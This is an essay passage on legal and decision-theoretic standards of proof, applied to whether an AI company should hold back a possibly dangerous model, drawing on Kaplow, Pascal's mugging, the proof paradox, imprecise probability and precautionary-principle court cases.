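The scintilla rule counts any likelihood ratio above 1 as enough. A company that used it to decide on launches would hold back every model the poor test flagged, at a total cost of 580, compared with 500 for doing nothing. The rule gives the right answer for every result only when the required ratio is exactly 1, which happens when the prior equals the threshold. With a prior of 5% and F at 1, M would have to be 19. Never acting and always acting would then both cost 950, so even slight evidence should decide between them, and following the poor test would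 cut the cost to 760. If M were higher than 19, the company should hold back models by default, even without test evidence, and launch only those with sufficiently reassuring results.

In one case that Kaplow works out, harm and no harm are equally likely beforehand and the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, so any ratio above 1 is enough. He does not connect this with the scintilla rule, so the comparison here extends his argument. He also mentions an exception, a model of law enforcement in which any ratio above 1 is enough whatever the prior probability. But that model assumes that wrongly punishing people does harm only by making obeying the law less worthwhile. It leaves out the benefits people lose when they give up harmless activities, and lost benefits are most of the harm done by holding back a safe AI model.

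The reasonable-inference standard can go wrong in the other direction. If the company acts only when a reasonable person could infer that the model is more likely dangerous than not, then with a prior of 5% it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19. If it requires clear and convincing evidence, taken to mean a probability of 75%, it needs a ratio above 57. A flag from the good test has a ratio of only 4.5, so under either version the company would launch every flagged model, at a cost of 500 instead of 240.

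The company can easily fix this by asking instead whether a reasonable person could put the probability of danger above 9.1%. *Anderson* similarly required judges to consider the evidence in light of the standard the jury would later apply. The quality of the company's standard then depends on the percentage it chooses, which has to come from the costs of the two errors.

The scintilla rule and the reasonable-inference standard usually decide only whether a case goes to a jury, so a false alarm does less harm than a wrong verdict would, and a lower threshold makes sense. Kaplow argues that the evidence needed to continue a case should also depend on how expensive the next stage will be. In one of his examples, a case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 should continue because the threshold, given its costs, is only 1.8, while a case with a ratio of 3.7 should end because its threshold is 5.6.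 The second case has stronger evidence, but continuing it might mean searching the files of a huge organisation. Neither rule adjusts for such differences in expense.

### Disputed costs

The formula needs two costs, and people disagree about both. Tribe concluded in *Trial by Mathematics* that scholars had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in the legal process, and that these methods conflict with other values even when they make trials more accurate. Kaplan himself had trouble deciding which consequences a jury should consider. A defendant's criminal record and a mandatory minimum sentence both affect the expected cost of a verdict. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Kaplan wanted jurors to know about mandatory minimum sentences but approved of keeping the defendant's record from them, in case it led them to convict an innocent man.

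Another problem is that an AI company doesn't bear the two costs equally. It loses revenue if it holds back a safe model, but most of the victims will be strangers if it launches a dangerous one. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm to others would set M at 1, and its threshold would rise from 9.1% to 50%.

These are good reasons to argue about the costs openly, but a company that refuses to estimate them still makes a decision that implies a ratio between them. If it launches a model with a 19% chance of being dangerous, it is acting as if a missed danger were less than about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. It may be willing to defend that ratio, or it may not have realized it was assuming one.

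The parties often don't need to agree on M. In the example, holding back the models that the good test flags and launching the rest is the right policy for any M between about 4.2 and 152, so someone who thinks a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm should make the same decisions as someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad. For the poor test, the range is only about 12.7 to 28.5. A better test therefore makes disagreement about M matter less.

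Some people object that it seems arbitrary to punish someone whose guilt is 95% probable and release someone at 94%. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, replies that almost any account of proof has sharp lines somewhere, and that percentages only make them visible. Under the cost rule, the two choices also have nearly the same expected cost near the threshold, so it makes little difference which side a case falls on. At a 9% probability of danger, for example, launching has an expected cost of 0.90 and holding back has an expected cost of 0.91.

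### Enormous harms

If M is large enough, the rule requires action on almost no evidence. Kaplow accepts this in moderate cases. In his example, a patient has a 20% chance of having a deadly condition, and a test provides no further information. The treatment would harm a healthy person a hundredth as much as it would benefit a sick one, so the patient should take it. He adds that even a small probability of disaster may be a good reason to refuse a licence to a nuclear power plant.

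But if a missed danger is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops below one in a billion, and no realistic test could show that the danger is less likely than that. Anyone could then stop any project by describing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far greater reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

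One reply is that acting may also have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. For example, the model the company holds back might have helped to stop a pandemic. This is a fair objection to counting remote possibilities on one side only, but it leaves the company comparing two numbers that nobody can estimate.

It also seems reasonable to believe the mugger less as his promises grow. If the probability that he will keep a promise falls at least as fast as the reward rises, a bigger promise gains him nothing. This reasoning works well against people who invent their stories, but it may not hold for every real danger.

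A third option is to ignore probabilities below some fixed level, but small risks add up when people take them many times. A regulator who ignored risks below one in a million would have no reason to set the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

None of these replies solves the problem, but the formula may still be useful in ordinary cases, where a missed danger is perhaps ten or a hundred times as bad as a false alarm and people can estimate the probabilities at least roughly. When M is so large that every possible test result leads to the same decision, more testing won't help. The people involved have to argue about whether the catastrophe is credible and what it would cost to prevent it.

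### How people respond to a threshold

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow argues that the cost rule misses much of what a legal standard does, because it weighs the two errors only at the verdict, while people know about the standard before they act. A lower threshold deters some people from doing harm, since they are more likely to be held liable. It also discourages some harmless activity, an effect he calls chilling. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict may turn away risky patients.

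If the purpose of a trial is to influence behaviour, Kaplow's rule is to impose liability when

likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain)

Here Chilled reflects how readily people give up harmless acts when the risk of punishment rises, and Deterred reflects the same for harmful acts. Loss is the benefit society loses with each harmless act given up, and Gain is the benefit of preventing each harmful one. The prior does not appear, and the likelihood that this particular defendant did wrong matters less than how people would change their behavior if the same ruling applied to everyone with similar evidence against them.

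A stricter standard of proof may increase the number of mistaken findings of liability. Suppose 1,000 firms are considering a harmless project, and under a lax standard each would have a 20% chance of being wrongly held liable. If that risk deters half of them, 500 go ahead and 100 are wrongly held liable. If a stricter standard lowers the chance to 15% and 900 firms go ahead as a result, 135 are wrongly held liable. Society may still be better off despite the extra mistakes, since it has 400 more useful projects. Kaplow describes a similar effect in criminal law. If a stricter standard weakens deterrence, more crimes lead to more investigations, and more innocent people may fall under suspicion.

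Kaplow says that how far this undermines the simple rule depends on the purpose of the decision. When an agency decides whether to approve a drug or license a plant, its main concern is what will happen next, and for such decisions he recommends weighing the probabilities by the gains and losses, as the simple rule does. The decision to hold back an AI model is mostly of this kind.

Drug approval also affects which drugs companies try to develop, and Kaplow would add these effects to both sides of the calculation. Similarly, developers who expect a test for biological weapons capability may remove dangerous material from the training data, or they may give up on a useful model for medical research. They have much less reason to make a dangerous model safe if they face the poor test, because doing so lowers the model's chance of being flagged only from 60% to 40%, compared with 90% to 20%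 under the good test.

Kaplow admits the data needed to estimate such effects are not readily available. A company can reasonably start with the simple rule and adjust the threshold if it sees developers responding. But it shouldn't assume the share of dangerous models will stay at 5% once everyone knows the threshold.

### Should scientists weigh the costs?

So far, the company's scientists have reported what they found, and its managers have then weighed the costs. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the work can be divided this way. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that it can't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought a scientist should want more evidence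 that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. The same finding may affect many decisions with different stakes, and a scientist cannot set one threshold that suits them all. For example, the evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to livestock but not to children. Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in something means accepting a further hypothesis about that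 confidence.

Jeffrey seems right that one can have a degree of confidence without accepting anything. But scientists also have to make decisions before they have any probability to report. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis, and Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists run similar risks when they choose methods and classify data. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined slides of rat livers from a single study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and reached different tumour counts. Classifying a borderline slide as a tumour made a false alarm about dioxin more likely, while classifying it as normal made it more likely that a real danger would be missed.

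People who test AI models face the same choice when they grade a half-right answer to a question about making a pathogen. Jeffrey's division of labour still has a practical advantage, because managers can decide how much weight to give each error if the graders report how many answers were borderline and how they scored them. If the graders mark every doubtful answer as dangerous to be safe, without telling the managers, and the managers then apply a 9.1% threshold to the total, the company has counted the harm of a missed danger twice.

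## When the evidence is thin or points both ways

The cost rule compares one probability with one threshold. The earlier example assumed that 5% of similar models are dangerous, but a company with a new kind of model may have no record of similar models from which to estimate a rate. Its advisers may also give it several different probabilities.

### How much evidence there is

Suppose the company is considering two models and puts the probability of danger at 5% for each. The first resembles 400 earlier models, 20 of which turned out to be dangerous. The second is a new kind of model, and its 5% is an adviser's guess, which deserves about as much trust as a record of 20 models, one of them dangerous.

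Both probabilities are below the 9.1% threshold, so a company that has to decide today should launch both models. But new evidence would change the second probability much more. If one more model of the first kind turned out to be dangerous, the probability for that kind would rise only to 5.2% (21 in 401). One more dangerous model of the second kind would raise its probability to 9.5% (the equivalent of 2 in 21), and the company should then hold back the next model of that kind.

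The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called this second property of evidence its weight. Weight is the amount of relevant evidence, regardless of which way it points. Keynes wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. He kept the distinction in his later economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) cites a footnote in his *General Theory* where he explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable".

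In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner gives an election-night example. One website relies on that morning's surveys and gives the Democrats a 75% chance of winning the House. Another also uses exit surveys, turnout figures and early results, and gives them 65%. Gardiner argues that a Democrat can reasonably be more pleased by the second forecast, because it is based on much better evidence.

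Evidence can point both ways even when there is plenty of it. In a good detective novel, Gardiner notes, the reader has dozens of clues that rule out many versions of the story but leave several suspects about equally likely. In *Chamberlain*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought two explanations had equal support when the plaintiff's evidence was little more than a crash and a disappearance. One new fact could have changed that case completely, while one more clue may barely change the novel reader's view of who did it.

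### The proof paradox

A high probability can seem a poor reason to find against someone, as in the taxi example, where one company ran 75% of the town's taxis. In another example, which Ross adapts from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 300 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can prove that they paid. The organisers sue John, who is known to have attended. The probability that he got in without paying is 70%, which is above the civil court's threshold of 50%, but most people would not want the court to find against him.

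In the criminal version, a video too poor to identify anyone shows 99 of 100 prisoners killing a guard while the other stands alone in a corner. If the state picks a prisoner at random and tries him, the probability of guilt is 99%, which is above the usual figures for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Probability of Guilt* (Günther, 2025) compares this with a trial in which there is no video, but a witness who saw the defendant join in makes his guilt 99% likely. The proof paradox is that many people would convict on the witness's word but not on the video, although the probability is the same.

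Courts have sometimes reacted the same way. In 1902 Maine's highest court required a plaintiff to produce evidence "other than a majority of chances", a ruling that Gardiner, in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, calls influential. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver named Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car. She didn't see whose bus it was, but only one company had a franchise to run buses on that street, so she sued it. The court ruled against her because a private or chartered bus could have used the street too. It granted that the mathematical chances perhaps "somewhat favor" her claim, but said that wasn't enough.

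### What the statistic leaves out

Gardiner argues that proving something means ruling out the ways it could be false, starting with the most ordinary. Suppose a woman claims that a man agreed to build her a conservatory. She might have mistaken a friendly remark for a promise. A signed contract rules this out, which is usually enough for a civil case. A stricter standard might also require her to show that she didn't forge the signature, perhaps by calling the man's secretary to testify that he planned to sign that morning. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt might require a notary's record as well, in case the secretary is lying. All three could still be conspiring, but that is too far-fetched to count. In the rodeo case, the most ordinary way the claim against John could be false is that he paid, and the attendance figures don't rule that out.

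This fits Betty Smith's case well, since the judge named the possibility her evidence hadn't ruled out. But someone has to decide which possibilities are far-fetched, and Gardiner doesn't settle exactly what makes them so. A judge who thought chartered buses hardly ever used that street at night could accept Gardiner's account and still rule for Smith.

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Knowledge and Legal Proof* (2022) that a court should convict only if the judge or jury knows that the defendant is guilty. As Günther explains her view, jurors who have seen only the video don't know this, because they can't rule out that the defendant is the man in the corner. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that the criminal standard of proof needs an explanation like this, since courts keep rejecting attempts to define it as a degree of confidence.

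However, Ross and Günther both think knowledge is too demanding a standard, because nobody can know something false. If several honest witnesses make the same mistake, a careful jury could convict an innocent person. The jury has behaved reasonably, but on Moss's account it has not met the standard of proof. Moss could reply that the jury reasonably thought it had. But then jurors need to be told when they may reasonably think they know, and telling them this is the main purpose of a standard of proof.

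Moss's account also depends on a moral rule that people should keep in mind that anyone may be an exception to a statistical generalization. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, gives this dependence as a reason to reject the account. Gardiner points out the odd result that careless jurors could convict a defendant whom careful ones would have to acquit. Jurors who follow the rule are thinking about the possibility that the defendant is the exception, so they don't know he is guilty. Jurors who break it may never think of that possibility, and so may count as knowing.

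Günther's own account requires only a rational belief in guilt, which can be false. He borrows a theory of belief from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who requires the probability to be high and also stable, meaning that it stays above one half if the believer learns anything compatible with the belief. Suppose the jurors in the video case learn that the innocent man is either Prisoner 1 or Prisoner 2. The probability that Prisoner 1 is guilty drops from 99% to exactly 50%, so they should not believe that he is guilty. The same is true of every other prisoner. In the eyewitness case, Günther considers only two possibilities, that she is right about Prisoner 1 or wrong. Nothing the jurors could learn about those two would lower the probability without showing that she was wrong, so the belief is stable. For a conviction, he also requires the probability to meet a threshold, such as 90%.

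But whether a belief is stable depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the jurors knew that exactly one prisoner was innocent and considered each prisoner separately, learning that it was Prisoner 1 or 2 could undermine the eyewitness testimony too. Günther accepts that rational belief depends on the division, but the philosopher Julia Staffel has shown that this can have awkward results. Suppose exactly one of four people gatecrashed, and the probability that it was the first is 60%. The belief that the first person did it is stable, but it becomes unstable if the jurors also consider an unrelated coin toss. If they then learned that either the first person was innocent or the coin had landed tails, the probability of guilt would fall to 3/7, or about 43%.

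Günther replies that sensible jurors ignore irrelevant possibilities. This deals with the coin example, but his account, like Gardiner's, now requires a judgement about which possibilities are relevant.

### The probabilist's reply

Probabilists think proof means reaching a high enough probability, and some conclude that the reluctance to use statistics is a mistake. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be able to support a criminal conviction. Ross does not go that far, but defends using statistics in some civil cases and tests people's reluctance by adding more statistics to the usual examples.

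In one variation, a bus injures a pedestrian on a route where the Blue company runs 75% of the buses and the Red company runs the rest. The tyre marks match 90% of Blue's buses but only 5% of Red's, and a hubcap left behind matches 96% of Blue's and 2% of Red's. If tyres and hubcaps vary independently, the odds that the bus was Blue are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. All of this evidence is statistical, yet it seems strange to let the Blue company off. Gardiner could answer that a Red bus is now too remote a possibility to matter. But if enough statistics can make a possibility remote, Gardiner and the probabilists disagree partly about how high the probability must be.

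DNA evidence is a harder case for anyone who rejects statistics. Police sometimes identify a suspect in an old crime only because his DNA matches a sample, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a random match. In a country of 60 million people, about six would match by chance, so a match doesn't mean there is only a one-in-ten-million chance that he is innocent, and the other evidence still matters. Ross avoids this problem by returning to the prison yard. If the DNA on a knife used in the killing matches one of the hundred prisoners, it seems far-fetched to say that a court shouldn't convict him.

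Refusing to use statistics also harms people. Many workers became fatally ill after handling asbestos for several negligent employers, but could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. British courts let them rely on estimates of how much asbestos each employer had exposed them to. Ross thinks this was right because the employers had all behaved badly and the workers would have received nothing under the usual rule for proving causation.

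The rodeo remains a problem for probabilists. The evidence against John applies equally to everyone in the stands, so a court that held him liable should hold all 1,000 liable, including the 300 who paid. A probabilist can answer that dismissing every claim would be wrong in 700 cases. But those who paid would have no way to avoid being found liable. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that this weakens the incentive to obey the law, because paying for admission would not change the evidence against the buyer. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough to affect how people behave.

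Gardiner objects instead that probabilists need a probability of guilt before the trial begins. Starting at 50% hardly fits the presumption of innocence, and any other figure looks arbitrary.

Ross concludes that courts should decide case by case whether statistics are enough. Criminal convictions are special because convicting someone means telling the community to blame them, and people rarely fully believe someone is guilty because of a statistic, except perhaps one as extreme as a DNA match.

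### Preventing harm without blaming anyone

These accounts may not apply to a company that holds back a model, because doing so doesn't condemn anybody. According to Ross, almost all accounts of this kind imply that courts shouldn't rely on bare statistics in either civil or criminal cases. But their standard examples end with a court holding someone responsible for something that has already happened.

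The strongest reason not to require knowledge or stable belief for preventive action is that this would rule out most precautions. A company that holds back any model with at least a 9.1% chance of being dangerous will often hold back one that is probably safe. If it had to know that a model was dangerous, or stably believe it, it could never hold one back when the probability of danger was below one half, even if releasing a dangerous model would be far worse than holding back a safe one.

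People often rely on bare statistics to prevent harm. If a food company learns that one jar in a hundred contains a deadly toxin but can't tell which, it recalls every jar. Gardiner's account allows for this. Police can meet the standards of reasonable suspicion and probable cause without ruling out the ordinary ways they might be wrong, because neither standard is a verdict. That helps explain why police may arrest more people for a crime than could have committed it.

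But prevention can also seriously harm people whom nobody blames. The patient in *Addington* had not been convicted of anything, but the U.S. Supreme Court still required clear and convincing evidence to commit him. Locking up a hundred people because one of them will probably kill someone would be wrong even if the state called each of them probably innocent. So part of what is wrong with convicting a random prisoner may be that he suffers a great loss because of the group he belongs to. Jars of food can't suffer such a loss, and for the purposes of this argument neither can AI models, though their developers and users may lose something. Ross doubts that large corporations are entitled to the same protection as individuals.

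The argument about incentives applies whether or not anyone is to blame. If a regulator held back every model above a certain size because 10% of such models are dangerous, developers would have even less reason to make their own models safe than under the poor test.

Gardiner's approach is also useful for checking an alarming test result. The graders may have misread the answers, the model may have memorised the questions, or the volunteers who used it may have known more biology than those who didn't. Testers should look into these possibilities, but the company can delay a launch before ruling them all out. It would need to rule out more of them before accusing a supplier of hiding a dangerous capability, because an accusation, unlike a delay, blames someone.

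### When the estimates cover a range

Suppose the company's advisers disagree about how likely the new model is to be dangerous. One compares it with every model released so far and estimates 2%. Another compares it only with the few models that did as well on hard laboratory questions and estimates 30%. Both comparisons are defensible, and so are others that give figures in between. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends using the imprecision of a probability to measure the weight of evidence, so that a wide range is a sign of thin evidence.

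The table gives the expected costs for four probabilities in this range, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed danger as 10.

| Probability of danger | Expected cost of launching | Expected cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 8.6% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 16% | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.70 |

A company that guards against the worst case compares the highest expected cost of each option, which is 3.00 for launching the model and 0.98 for holding it back. It therefore holds the model back.

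The usual objection is that this rule gives too much power to the most pessimistic estimate. If nineteen advisers said 2% and one said 30%, the answer would be the same. With 2% as the lowest estimate, anyone who can get a figure above 9.8% onto the list can stop the launch. The company can exclude estimates that lack a good argument, but then the decision depends on how good an argument it demands.

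Averaging takes account of every estimate. The average of 2% and 30% is 16%, which is above the threshold, so the company again holds the model back. But forecasters sometimes average the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds of danger are 1 to 49 on the first estimate and 3 to 7 on the second, which gives a probability of about 8.6%, so the company should launch. Even with ordinary averaging, it should launch if it gives the 30% estimate less than about a quarter of the weight. Critics object that the average hides how little evidence there is. That matters less if the company must decide today, since its expected costs depend only on the average. They also object that the choice of method and weights is arbitrary. This is more serious, although advisers can at least argue openly about how much weight each estimate deserves.

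A permissive rule allows any choice that some estimate in the range supports. The 2% estimate supports launching and the 30% estimate supports holding back, so the company may do either. This rule reflects the uncertainty in the evidence, but it gives no guidance when the company most needs it, and managers who want to launch will choose the estimate that lets them.

The rule can also permit choices that make no sense together. Suppose an insurer offers to pay the company 100 if the model proves dangerous, for a premium of 10. The company may refuse, because at a probability of 2% the insurance is worth only 2. Another firm then offers to pay the company 15 to insure it on the same terms. The company may refuse this too, because at 30% it would expect to pay out 30. Yet accepting both offers would have earned it 5 whether or not the model proved dangerous. A defender of the rule could require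 the company to use the same estimate for both decisions, but would still have to say how long the company must keep using it.

New evidence doesn't always settle whether to act. If the good test from the earlier example clears the model, the range falls to between 0.3% and 5.1%, and the company should launch under all three rules. But if the test flags the model, the range becomes 8.4% to 66%, which still includes the threshold, so the permissive rule still allows either choice. The range is also wider than before, even though the company has more evidence. If width measures weight, Keynes was wrong to think that new evidence always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* describes a similar doubt from Jochen Runde, who argues that new evidence can reveal that we knew less than we thought.

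A company that began with no opinion at all would be worse off, because its range of estimates would stay as wide as ever after any number of tests. If it allowed every probability between 0 and 1, some estimates would be so close to 0 that even a flag left them tiny, and others so close to 1 that passing the test hardly lowered them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses this objection, pressed by Roger White and Aron Vallinder, which philosophers call inertia. The company can avoid it by excluding the most extreme estimates before testing begins, but it needs a reason for doing so other than the test results.

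## Who must prove what when a risk is uncertain

After the good test flagged the new model, the advisers' estimates ran from 8.4% to 66%, a range that still included the company's threshold of 9.1%. A company in this position needs a default for what to do if nobody settles the question. Choosing that default also places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to change it.

### How the default decides

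A safety policy can set its default through one of two triggers. A rule-in trigger calls for action once someone has shown that the danger exists, while a rule-out trigger calls for action unless someone has shown that it doesn't. Suppose the company treats the danger as shown when every estimate is above 9.1% and as ruled out when every estimate is below 9.1%. The table gives the company's decision under each trigger as results from the good test come in. The last row assumes that the two tests err independently.

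| Test results so far | Range of estimates | Rule-in trigger | Rule-out trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% to 30% | Launch | Hold back |
| One test clears the model | 0.3% to 5.1% | Launch | Launch |
| One test flags the model | 8.4% to 66% | Launch | Hold back |
| Two tests flag the model | 29% to 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

With no test results, the launch goes ahead under the rule-in trigger and stops under the rule-out trigger. A single flag is evidence of danger, but it doesn't change either decision.

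Defaults matter even when everyone agrees on the probability of danger, if the side with the burden of proof has to meet a high standard. A company that launches unless someone proves danger with 95% certainty holds back only when the probability of danger is above 95%, while a company that holds back unless someone proves safety with 95% certainty does so whenever that probability is above 5%. If the aim is to minimize expected harm, the 95% threshold makes sense when a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger, and the 5% threshold makes sense when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Although both companies require the same certainty, their policies imply harm ratios that differ by a factor of 361.

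The default also affects who looks for evidence. Under the rule-in trigger, a developer that wants to launch has little reason to test, because it can launch an untested model and a test might find a risk that stops the launch. Under the rule-out trigger, the developer has to test, and it usually has the best access to the model. But it also has a reason to choose tests that the model will pass, so someone else needs to check them. The rule-out trigger also blocks the launch by default, so people who want to stop it for other reasons don't have to produce any evidence of risk.

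A default of leaving things alone stops a new model from launching but lets a product already in the shops stay on sale. The best-known court cases concern substances already in use, so the authority that wanted to restrict them had to show some evidence of risk, and the parties disputed how much was needed.

### Lead, benzene and antibiotics

Under the precautionary principle, people need not wait for proof before guarding against a serious danger. According to the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't require anyone to act. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing, which makes them rule-out triggers.

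American judges faced a similar question in the 1970s, in a case about lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency found a significant risk of harm and ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps. By 1979, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975), petrol could average no more than 0.5 grams of lead per gallon. The manufacturers sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm.

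The challengers won at first. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the rules in January 1975 as arbitrary and capricious. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules in March 1976. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the majority held that the agency could assess the risk of harm and, if it was significant, act before the harm happened. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of a great harm may endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one. This resembles the expected harm in the cost rule, but it leaves out the cost of a false alarm.

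The majority also gave great weight to the agency's reading of "will endanger". Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* observed that Wright could fit the decision into ordinary judicial review only by playing down how unusual this kind of prediction was. That criticism seems fair, because a judge has much more trouble checking a forecast about harm that nobody has yet measured than checking whether an agency considered the studies in front of it.

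In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter position in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA had little evidence of harm at ten parts per million or below. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, under which it assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

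The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said OSHA first had to show that it was at least more likely than not that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. His opinion set a threshold for the risk ("significant") and one for the evidence ("more likely than not"), and it put the burden of proof on OSHA, whose policy had placed it on industry.

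Stevens did not require certainty. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be. He also let the agency interpret its data cautiously, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that this made workers bear the risk when scientists could not measure it. He was right about the effect, because OSHA did not adopt the same limit of one part per million until 1987, nine years after its first attempt, when it included an estimate of the deaths the limit would prevent. But Stevens also had a point, because OSHA's policy would have justified the lowest feasible limit for any substance that causes cancer at some dose, whatever the evidence about low doses.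 The EPA had at least studied how lead from cars was reaching people at existing levels.

The leading European case, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*, is about antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned four of these additives. Doctors also treated people with the same drugs or closely related ones, and the Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to humans. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban.

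Pfizer had a good argument. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the Danish data behind the ban and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The committee also said that nobody could fully assess the risk without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. When Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

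The court upheld the ban in 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) sets out the court's reasoning. An authority does not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but it cannot act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". It must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If it rejects the advice of its expert committee, it must give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard. The Council could point to three studies linking virginiamycin in feed to resistance in humans, and the court noted that resistance, once it develops, is practically irreversible.

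Pfizer had accused the Council of trying to eliminate all risk. The court agreed that this would be unlawful but found that the Council had not done it, according to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002). The court mostly left the Council to decide how much evidence, between conjecture and proof, was enough to act on. Pfizer therefore could not win by showing that the evidence was inconclusive. A judge had already refused to suspend the ban in 1999 because, as the Court of Justice of the European Union reported, nobody could rule out the risk and the consequences might be very serious.

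Segnana approves of the judgment, arguing that political bodies should decide how much risk is acceptable because they answer to the public. But the committee's view that the data were too thin to justify a ban was about how much evidence a ban requires, not how much risk is acceptable. If Rudner was right that the evidence required depends on how bad a mistake would be, the Council was entitled to set its own threshold, and the court's demand for proper scientific reasons was a sensible check on how it did so.

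An American court reached the opposite result on other feed antibiotics. Reuters' *U.S. court upholds FDA animal feed policy despite health concern* (2014) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discouraged the use of penicillin and some tetracyclines in healthy animals but did not ban it. Campaigners wanted the agency to begin withdrawing approval. FeedNavigator's *US appeals court upholds FDA action on judicious use of antibiotics* (2014) reports that the appeals court sided with the agency by two votes to one. Judge Lynch, for the majority, accepted that the FDA could prefer voluntary restraint to a long administrative process and probable lawsuits. Judge Katzmann dissented because the ruling let the FDA openly declare a drug unsafe and then refuse to withdraw it.

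The drugs and the laws were different, so the comparison is imperfect. But both courts deferred to the authority, so the authority's choice of default decided whether farmers could keep using the drugs. Deference has limits in Europe too. According to the press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU level* (2018), the General Court upheld restrictions on three insecticides because of the danger to bees. It annulled most of the measures against a fourth, fipronil, because the European Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact.

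### How often precaution turns out to be needless

Critics of the precautionary principle expect it to produce many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner checked this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, most of which is about missed dangers. While preparing an earlier volume, the report's editors had invited industry to submit examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

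To find false alarms, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. They then compared each case with current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and then individual journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it.

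Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu scare, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight. The swine flu mistake did the most harm to people. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and Hansen and Tickner say the response caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. The other false alarms did mainly economic harm.

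About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For example, a US government programme found in 1996 that acid rain, which critics had dismissed, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still unsettled in another third, including the case of mobile phones and brain cancer. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, or cases where a precaution against one risk had created another.

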